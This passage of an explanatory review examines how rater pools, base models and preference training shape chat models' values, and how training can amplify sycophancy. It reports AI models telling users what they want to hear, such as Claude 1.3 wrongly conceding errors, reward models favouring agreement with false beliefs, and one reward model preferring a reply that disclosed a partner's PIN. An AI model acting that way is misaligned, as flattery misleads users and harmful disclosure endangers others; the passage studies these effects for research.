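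A small share of the variance can still change what a model learns. An American pool would teach a reward model that the default reply usually beats the three alternatives combined, and an Indian pool would teach it the opposite. But on the values that Zhang and colleagues measured, a pool of secular American graduates mostly leaves out the same kinds of people in Texas as in Bihar. The second step of the argument, that groups differ in what they approve of, therefore holds better for groups defined by outlook than by nationality, at least on everyday prompts. Countries could differ more on requests where politeness or saving face matters.

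### How similar replies hide disagreement

Raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, a believer and an atheist may well choose the same one, and the dataset will record agreement.

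To see how often this happens, the team gave the survey's prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced reply. GPT-4o matched the researchers' labels 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly every model's average fell on the secular and self-expression side, and the models' range covered only 41% of the human scores. The models leaned the same way slightly less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

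The 41% figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because each model's average covers all of the relevant prompts while each person's covers only a handful, and averages over fewer choices vary more. But that can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

Developers usually get the replies for a comparison by running a model several times independently, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four such replies included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If the draws are independent and equally likely to be traditional, 15% corresponds to about one traditional reply in 25. Only about 8% of pairs would then contain one traditional reply and one of another kind, so a rater who cares about the difference would rarely be able to express that preference.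 Raising the randomness doesn't reliably help, since it varies the wording more than the values.

The team's remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a single model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

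They then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They took PRISM's opening prompts and had the AI judge act as a rater who always favours one value, for example by choosing the more traditional reply. They trained two Llama models on these choices with several standard methods and compared the results with the original models. When the replies came from ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, which is no better than chance, even with PRISM's original replies from 21 different models. With negatively correlated replies from one model, they did so around 70 to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same preferences throughout, so the difference came from the replies.

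PRISM may therefore understate how much its participants disagree, and so may any data from raters who choose between similar replies. A company that hires raters in thirty countries and shows them four versions of the same secular advice will learn little about where they differ. Contrasting replies have the opposite bias, because they make people choose between faith and secularism when an ordinary request for advice may never raise that choice. The experiment shows that standard data can miss such disagreements, but it does not measure how often they matter to users.

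Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It is separate from the YouGov survey, and the team hired different people for it through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour.

| | People | Where | Language | Replies to the opening prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | 99% English | Up to four, each from a different model |
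| YouGov survey | 15,000 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Local languages, plus English in India | Three chosen to differ in values, one default |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Same five countries | 66% not English | Three negatively correlated, one default |

The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons. Its most useful feature for studying culture is that at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly compare people's choices on the same prompt. In PRISM, one person rated each conversation, so researchers have to find participants who happened to ask the same thing. The typical rater also made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to distinguish a person's consistent preferences from random choices. Researchers have also used the dataset to study sycophancy.

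### Saying yes and wanting to hear it

For sycophancy, it matters most whether people in some cultures like agreement more than people in others. The values in the YouGov survey matter less, because a reply can flatter or contradict the user whether it is traditional or secular.

A related habit is acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Someone who agrees that people can change their basic qualities, and then agrees that they can't, is acquiescing. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) measured acquiescence in 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations by averaging their agreement with 19 statements, about half of them worded in reverse. Differences between groups made up about 25% of the variance, and differences between individuals within groups made up the rest. That is far more than the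 3% for the default Llama reply, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because averaging over 19 answers removes much of the noise in a single choice and so raises the share due to groups.

The differences are also fairly stable. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of large cross-national surveys. It found that mostly the same nations were high or low, even though the surveys used different questions and samples. In Harzing's study of 26 countries, acquiescence was lowest in Japan, low in Northern and Western Europe, and high in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. *Acquiescence response styles* (2017) covers almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries and attributes 15% of the variance to national differences in corruption and collectivism, the priority a culture gives to the group over the individual. Education and conservatism explained some of the differences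 within countries.

People who say yes a lot don't necessarily want chatbots to say yes to them. One reason is that the tendency to say yes depends heavily on how the question is put. When Smith and colleagues had the same people read short portraits of others and say how similar each was to themselves, those who said "like me" most often were largely not the ones who had agreed most with ordinary statements. Yes-saying was more common in cultures that value harmony when people responded to ordinary statements, but more common in cultures that value self-reliance when they responded to portraits. If changing the format changes who says yes, acquiescence is a poor guide to something as different as which chatbot replies people prefer.

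Agreeing is also different from enjoying agreement. A person might agree with statements on a questionnaire to keep things pleasant and still expect frank advice from an expert. The closest evidence concerns whether people like those who resemble them, including in their attitudes. In *Do birds of a feather universally flock together?* (2009), Heine, Foster and Spina asked 60 Canadian and 89 Japanese students to compare themselves with their best friend, someone they felt neutral about and someone they disliked. Both groups saw their attitudes as closest to their friend's, but the pattern was stronger among the Canadians. Across the paper's experiments, differences in self-esteem helped explain the gap, which suggests that people like those who resemble them partly because it helps them think well of themselves.

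If that also holds for chatbots, the preference for agreement could be strongest in cultures where people care most about thinking well of themselves, which are not necessarily those where people say yes most often. But the evidence on similarity is mixed. Heine and colleagues cite a 1971 study that found people were about equally attracted to others with similar attitudes in Hawaii, Texas, Mexico, Japan and India, though they have doubts about its method. Findings about liking a friend who shares one's politics also may not apply to liking a chatbot that praises one's plan.

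Studies of sycophantic chatbots show that many people like them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies. Neither result compares countries. No published study appears to measure both acquiescence and a preference for agreeable chatbots in the same people across several cultures, so the link between the two is a guess.

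Asking people what they want from AI doesn't settle which answers they prefer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted from AI, but warns that they may prefer something else in use. PRISM partly supports that warning. Most participants said before they started that factual replies were important, but the qualities they called important beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices.

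Acquiescence, the tendency to agree, also can't directly bias a choice between two replies, because the rater has to pick one either way. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point about questionnaires, where ranking the options removes yes-saying by definition. Response habits are a greater risk when people judge replies one at a time, as with thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. If Brazilians give more thumbs up than Japanese users for every kind of reply, a company that compares raw approval rates will wrongly interpret that habit as a difference in preferences.

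### Ratings that are not settled preferences

Comparing preferences across cultures assumes that raters have preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. It draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers on subjects they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. If raters do the same, some apparent disagreement between cultures might not reflect a real difference in preferences.

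In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly the same thing twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant said "Hello" to a model three times, got the same friendly greeting back each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers treat the first participant as having no real preference about the greeting. They think the second did have relevant views but weighed them differently each time, since a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

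They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%, unless a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs or the median excludes raters who were never inconsistent. The overall figure seems safer to use.

PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety system 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters therefore pulled the results towards leniency as well as adding random error.

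The scale itself may cause part of that pattern. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency tends to keep the strictest raters. That doesn't make them right, and Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering this way produces better reward models.

The PRISM result is also less damaging for preference training than it looks, because Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores from separate occasions, whereas a reward model learns from choices between replies seen together. A participant whose standards drift from one day to the next can score the same greeting 10 and then 100 and still prefer it to a rude one both times. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be fairly stable when one reply is clearly better, and less stable on questions of harm, politics or emotional support. Cultures probably differ most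 on those same questions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that many datasets don't reliably record which rater made which choice, so it is often impossible to check whether a rater's preferences are stable.

Random answers would usually make cultures look more alike than they are. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 20% in another truly prefer the warmer of two replies. If a fifth of raters in both places pick at random, the observed figures become 74% and 26%, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 48. Random answers create a false difference only if they are more common in one country than another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics explained almost none of the variation in consistency, which is mildly reassuring, although they weren't comparing countries.

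Consistent errors are more worrying for comparisons between cultures. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer the same way every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. If the two readings are common in different countries, or if a translation favours one of them, what looks like a cultural difference in preferences will partly be a difference in how people understood the question. The explanations raters wrote for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment offer one way to tell these apart.

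## What reward models take over from their raters

The third step of the argument is that training leads chat models to give everyone the kind of replies that one group approves of. For this to happen, the raters' outlook must affect the reward model's scores, and those scores must affect what the chat model writes. Researchers have tested the first link by scoring replies that differ in a single respect, such as the country they mention, and the second by comparing chat models before and after training. Both kinds of test have found skews, but tracing those skews back to the raters has been much harder.

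### The Starling country scores

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) made the first direct measurement. The researchers gave Starling 7B, a public reward model, the question "Where are you from?" and had it score the answer "I am from [country]" for different countries. English-speaking Western countries scored higher than countries in the Middle East and Africa, though no answer was more helpful than another.

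For a broader test, they collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag, and wrote a template answer to each. They used Starling to score each answer with each of 181 countries filled in, ranked the countries by score, reversed the order for questions where being named is an insult, and averaged the ranks. The United States ranked above 99.4% of the other countries. Gallup had asked Americans to rate 21 of the countries, and Starling's order had a correlation of 0.93 with the Americans' order in 2017 and 0.85 in 2023, where 1 means an identical order.

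These figures support only limited conclusions. Morocco came first in the full ranking, and Japan and India were both in the top five of the Gallup countries. The preferences also varied widely across questions. Random placement among 181 countries would give an average rank of 91, and even the United Kingdom, the highest of the Gallup countries, averaged only 68. Ryan and colleagues compared the scores only with American opinion. People in many countries would probably put Canada above North Korea, so the match with Gallup doesn't show that the ranking is specifically American.

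The larger problem is that Starling had no human raters. It learned from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the replies. The country scores might reflect GPT-4's preferences, Starling's base model, or the internet text both models were trained on, but they can't directly show the outlook of a group of human raters.

The reward model's ranking of countries also seems not to have carried over to the chat model that people use. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again for each chat model, by the probability it gave each answer. The ranking from the chat model trained with Starling's scores was similar to that of its base model, Mistral, and had little in common with the reward model's. The researchers attribute this to the training prompts, which rarely included opinionated questions about countries, so training hardly rewarded or penalized the chat model's answers to them.

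### What changed at each stage

Before preference training, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to imitate example answers. Ryan and colleagues compared chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral at different stages of training, which helps show which stage introduced a skew.

In one test, models were given transcripts of a guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English, and had to name the secret word from one player's hints. The base models named the word 5 to 8% of the time, and their accuracy differed by about one percentage point between dialects. After further training, the gap was as large as 17 points. Nearly all of that gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Preference training then changed little.

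Users of other languages often benefited too, although the developers were mostly trying to build English assistants. On a reading test in nine languages, accuracy rose in most of them and never fell significantly. Results were mixed on a harder test that required extracting an answer from a passage, and every model got worse in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues traced the gains to the example answers, which here too seem to have mattered more than the preference data. About 13% of the example answers used to train Tülu 2, one of the chat models, were in languages other than English, largely by accident, and just 71 were in Bengali.

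Opinions are more directly relevant to the argument. Ryan and colleagues took 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely each model's answers matched each country's. The table shows how many percentage points more similar each model's answers were to American answers than to those of three other countries.

| Compared with | Llama 2 (base model) | Llama 2 Chat |
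|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models showed similar trends, and American opinion didn't clearly gain on German or Australian opinion in any of them. Training therefore shifted these models a few points towards Western answers. Llama 2 Chat is the only one of the four whose preference data came from people. Meta never released the version fine-tuned only on example answers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's shift came from those answers and how much from raters.

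### African American Language

Reward models can also treat users within one country differently. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 comparisons from a standard test of reward models and used rule-based software to rewrite the prompts and replies in this variety, assuming that the better reply would remain better. All 17 reward models they tested then picked the better reply less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but scored a reply that disclosed the number higher when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

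All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of a reply above the version that software had rewritten in African American Language, even when the user's message was in African American Language. The rewritten replies may have scored lower because their wording was unnatural. Speakers who checked one of the two rewriting tools rated its sentences about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues repeated the scoring with 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two favoured neither. But a tweet with no prompt is not much like a chatbot's reply. Whether the models penalise the dialect in general is therefore unsettled, and unnatural wording may also explain some of the lost accuracy.

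Mire and colleagues found that African American Language is scarce in the datasets used to train reward models, and they suggest this as a partial explanation. If they are right, the fault lies in the text that raters saw, and hiring Black raters to judge the same prompts and replies would not fix it. It is also unclear whether a reward model should favour replies in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

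### Whose opinions score well

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score every possible answer to hundreds of survey questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population that had taken the survey, and compared them with the real answers of 60 American groups. A second comparison used the participants in the PRISM dataset.

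How well reward models matched people varied more between models than between demographic groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' match with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. However, the models tended to match the same American groups best, and their rankings of groups had an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and much lower for levels of education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

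The reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well. Most known raters have degrees, so if the models had simply reproduced their raters' opinions, graduates should have ranked higher. At least two of the seven models, Starling and UltraRM, learned from AI judges, which also makes a shared pool of human raters an unlikely source of the common ranking.

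Part of that ranking may be an artefact of how it is calculated. A reward model that gives two answers nearly equal scores is treated as a population split 50–50, so it looks closer to a group split 55–45 than to one split 90–10, whatever the question is about. Groups with firm views would rank low for every such model, and Elle did find that people at the political extremes ranked among the worst. The consistent order may therefore reflect which groups are internally divided more than whose views the scores favour.

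Elle also added descriptions of the respondent to the reward models' input, for example that the respondent was born female. This barely changed the results and often made them match the described group less closely. A developer probably can't correct a reward model's skew just by adding a description of the user.

### The same choices on different base models

A reward model begins as a language model, so it may have acquired its biases before it was trained on any rater's choices. This is the most serious alternative to the claim that raters are responsible, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

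The researchers asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, members of the team had found that "Love" scored highest in a reward model built on Google's Gemma, while "Freedom" scored highest in one built on Meta's Llama, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. This time they tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question. The models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The team found the same difference in the underlying language models, including versions that had not yet been trained as assistants.

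Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, changing the base model and keeping the preference data and training settings the same. With a dataset of about 77,000 choices, the models built on Llama and Gemma moved towards each other during the first third of training and then stopped converging. About 100,000 choices from a different dataset removed most of the gap between them, but reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, stayed apart from the other two.

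Raters' choices did move the scores, and enough choices could largely override the difference between Llama and Gemma on this one dimension. But many datasets have fewer comparisons than that would take. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 has about 40,000, so a reward model trained on it alone might keep much of its base model's values. Single words are also a limited measure of values, and Christian and colleagues caution that correcting many values at once could take more data.

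None of the skews in the Starling, dialect or survey studies can be attributed to raters without ruling out this kind of inheritance. Such inheritance would also explain why Elle found such large differences between reward models.

### Changing only the raters

The cleanest way to isolate the raters' effect is to have different groups judge the same replies, then train otherwise identical models on each group's judgements. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany score replies to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven language models with direct preference optimization, using equal numbers of ratings from each group they compared.

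Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was almost as large. Models trained on women's ratings were three to four points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on ratings of one quality had no clear effect on the other, so raters mainly influenced the quality they had rated.

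This is good evidence that changing the raters changes the model, but weaker evidence about which model's replies show more emotional awareness, because OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored them. Human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but if its scoring is closer to how White liberals judge emotional awareness, that would explain part of the gap. Conservative and Black participants had also given the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness. Raters who find most replies acceptable give a model less to learn from, which could produce the same gap even if all the raters valued the same things.

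How the researchers combined the ratings sometimes mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, using the majority verdict reduced it by 16, and keeping only the replies on which everyone agreed reduced it by 4. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies, so the last method discards most of the data, which probably explains some of its poor result. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it also leaves one label per reply. A developer may therefore lose more by filtering out disagreement than it gains by recruiting a broader pool of raters.

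Ali and colleagues divided their raters by gender, politics and ethnicity when they trained the models, but didn't compare Americans with Germans, so the experiment doesn't show how much a rater's country matters. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal, which limits how clearly a model could reflect any group's outlook.

### Why ordinary preference data moves opinions so little

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through training to see how much preference training changes them. They used 550 questions adapted from PRISM's prompts, on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

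Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect, and the effect appeared early. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, barely raised the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. The models were picking up the stances in their training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

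Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the answers much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which seems a little too strong, because two of the three training methods they tried raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 20 and 27 points. Most of the other shifts were around 10 points or less.

The likely reason is that the winning and losing replies in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone and style. A rater who strongly opposes immigration can't express that view by choosing between two politely neutral replies. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with replies that all lean secular. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing reply, and marked the same side as the winner throughout. When the supportive side won, direct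 preference optimization raised support for immigration by 53 points. The standard reinforcement-learning method barely changed it, probably because that method penalizes drifting from the starting point.

Preference training can teach a model opinions, but the usual data gives it little opportunity to. The same finding suggests that raters influence a model's tone much more than its opinions, since the replies they compare differ mostly in tone.

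### From English to other languages

Multilingual models mostly seem to express similar political opinions across languages, so raters whose approval shapes a model's English replies may also influence its replies in other languages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) first put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse. Their opinions varied little by language, although surveys find clear differences between the countries concerned. The few exceptions included stronger support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

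Similar answers could still be a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues changed two small models' opinions in English and checked whether their opinions in other languages changed too. They made two sets of 20,000 training examples from sentences in English-language party manifestos, marking the left-wing answer as preferred throughout one set and the right-wing answer throughout the other. The models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. After training, one model showed no significant differences between languages. The other showed a significant difference on the welfare state after right-wing training.

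No raters took part in the experiment, and manifestos contain far more politics than ordinary preference data, so we can't use the size of the shift to predict what a real rater pool would do. The experiment does show that English-only training can affect people who write in another language. It is less certain whether it affects users outside the West as easily. Weeber and colleagues cite earlier work in which English preference training reduced stereotypes in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones, but their own test covers only five Western languages.

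Manners may also carry over less completely than opinions. A rater working in English doesn't choose between the German *du* and *Sie*, the familiar and formal words for "you", so English data has no direct examples of when to use each. A general preference for informality or reassurance could still carry over.

### How AI judges pass on a skew

Starling is not unusual in having no human raters. GPT-4 supplied the preference data for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, and Bhatia and colleagues note that machine-written, machine-scored replies are common in widely used datasets.

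A skew in human raters' preferences can persist when a chat model replaces them. Suppose a company trains a chat model on the choices of raters who like a particular kind of reassurance. Another developer then uses that model to choose the better of two replies, and records thousands of its choices. If the model has learned to favour that reassurance, the new dataset will favour it too, and so will any reward model fitted to that dataset, even though the second developer employed no human raters.

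An AI judge can also make a preference look more widely shared than it was. If 70% of the original raters preferred the reassuring reply, a judge that always picks the reply it scores higher may choose reassurance every time. Its labels would then leave out the preference of the other 30%, and training might exaggerate the majority's preference further.

A judge's verdicts also depend on its own base model, its example answers and the criteria its developer wrote, not only on any human raters whose preferences shaped its training. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that language models used to label content for moderation match some demographic groups better than others. This shows that the models aren't neutral stand-ins for people, but not where their leanings came from. None of the studies described here traced a particular preference from a human pool, through a judge, into a second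 model. Such transfer is plausible, but how much it contributes is unknown.

### How much comes from the raters

Raters seem to have only a small effect that researchers can trace on a chat model's opinions. Swapping the raters moved Ali and colleagues' models by three to five points on the very qualities the raters had judged, while changing the example answers moved stances on immigration by tens of points. These figures use different scales, so they can't be converted into percentages of a model's outlook. Western answers to survey questions are weak evidence that Westerners rated a chat model, because base models, example answers and AI judges can all produce the same result.

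Tone could well be different, because it comes up with every prompt and is what raters most often have to choose between. The five-point differences in emotional awareness are the closest thing to a direct measurement, but they come from a small experiment with far less data than a commercial developer would use. If raters are a source of sycophancy, it is more likely because they prefer warmth and validation than because of their views on politics or religion.

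## How a small preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can produce a model that agrees far too often, because preference training pushes the model towards whichever replies score higher rather than reproducing raters' preferences in proportion. How strongly the model favors agreement depends on how hard the developer trains against the reward model and on how the model behaved beforehand.

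### What Anthropic's comparisons reward

The best-known attempt to trace sycophancy to raters is Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It first showed that five assistants of the time often told users what they wanted to hear. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers. The researchers then looked for a cause in hh-rlhf, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic had used to train its models.

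They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature was scored +1 if the first reply had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if neither stood out. They fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to these scores, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability that raters prefer the first reply. "Bayesian" means the fitting starts from a prior assumption, here that each weight is probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive.

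The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside the data it was fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of being preferred, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. The effects were small. With everything else equal, a single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Truthful replies also had an advantage. Matching a user's views includes agreeing with a user who is right, so the result isn't purely a measure of sycophancy. The regression controls for truthfulness, but only as accurately as GPT-4 judged which reply was truer.

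Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people prefer agreement to correction, using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a model wrote a reply that corrected the user and 4,096 replies that persuasively agreed, and the researchers kept the agreeing reply that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared the two replies without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the average crowdworker chose the sycophantic reply more than 35% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

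This is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement than it sounds. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't check the facts, so many of them probably failed to spot a false claim. The reward model for Claude 2 did somewhat worse, scoring the sycophantic reply above the full correction on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It also scored sycophantic replies above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, but a person might reasonably dislike being contradicted without explanation.

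Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes during reinforcement learning. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, it repeated users' mistakes less often and was less swayed by their wrong guesses. Raters' preferences alone therefore don't determine whether sycophancy rises or falls.

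### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when training increases sycophancy. It starts from the usual training objective, with β as the optimisation strength. This β is the inverse of Liu and colleagues' τ, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a larger β means more drift.

For a given prompt, the model that does best on this objective gives each reply y the probability

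new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reply's score and Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training in this idealised form creates no new replies. It only makes high-scoring ones more common and low-scoring ones rarer.

Now let g(y) be 1 if a reply endorses the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g is then the share of replies that endorse the belief. Write E for an average over the starting model's replies. That share is E[g] before training and E[g·e^(β·r)] / Z afterwards. Since Z is E[e^(β·r)], subtracting one from the other gives

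change = (E[g·e^(β·r)] − E[g]·E[e^(β·r)]) / Z

The expression in brackets is the covariance of g and e^(β·r), which is positive when endorsing replies tend to have the larger weights. When β is small, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r and Z is close to 1, so the formula simplifies to

change ≈ β × covariance of g and r

This is the first-order result, and it holds for any behaviour that g might describe, including long replies or refusals. For a yes-or-no behaviour it becomes simpler still. Suppose a share p of the starting model's replies endorse the belief, with an average score of r₁, and the rest have an average score of r₀. Then E[g·r] is p·r₁, and the overall average score is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀. Putting these into the covariance gives

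change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

Weak training therefore increases sycophancy if replies that endorse the belief score higher on average than other replies, and reduces it if they score lower. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model endorses the belief half the time. It is close to zero when the model almost never does, because there are then few endorsing replies to amplify.

Harder training can reverse the result, because e^(β·r) then gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every endorsing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, scores 5. Endorsing replies average 1 and corrections average 0.5. If a model starts out endorsing the belief half the time, training at strength 0.2 raises that share to 51%. At strength 1, the unusually good corrections get most of the weight, and the share falls to 15%.

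### Where the reward gap comes from

The gap between r₁ and r₀ depends on how raters choose when one reply endorses the belief and the other doesn't. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits raters' choices and there is enough data, Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap equals the average log-odds of the endorsing reply winning such a comparison. (The log-odds of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 at 50%.)

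This average log-odds can be negative even when endorsing replies win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten endorsing replies each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.1, so weak training would make the model slightly less sycophantic. Counting how often raters prefer agreement can therefore give the wrong prediction about whether training will increase or reduce sycophancy.

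Raters might favour replies that endorse a user's belief because they find agreement supportive, even when they don't share the belief, or because they share it. Only raters who find agreement supportive teach the model to agree with every user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that shared beliefs add most to sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as in PRISM.

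### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure reward gaps, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions on which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 replies that supported the user's position and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the replies. The factual replies scored higher on average on most prompts, but the replies that sided with the user scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them.

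The researchers next sampled several replies to each prompt from a different model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This test was fairly easy to pass, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to score the replies. They also found that a public model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

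The opposite instructions may have changed the replies' tone as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models might reward an encouraging or assertive style rather than agreement itself. Some of the questions are also poor tests of truthfulness. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

They propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic, and they prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible while doing so. They didn't test the correction, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty worked. The correction requires a reliable detector of endorsement, which is hard to build because people can endorse a belief through what they leave out. It also doesn't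 remove any sycophancy the model had before preference training.

### Two groups in one rater pool

Shapira and colleagues treat raters as one population, but their formula shows how the make-up of the pool could affect the reward gap. Suppose group A prefers the endorsing reply 60% of the time and group B prefers it 40% of the time. If 80% of the pool is group A, raters choose the endorsing reply 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24.

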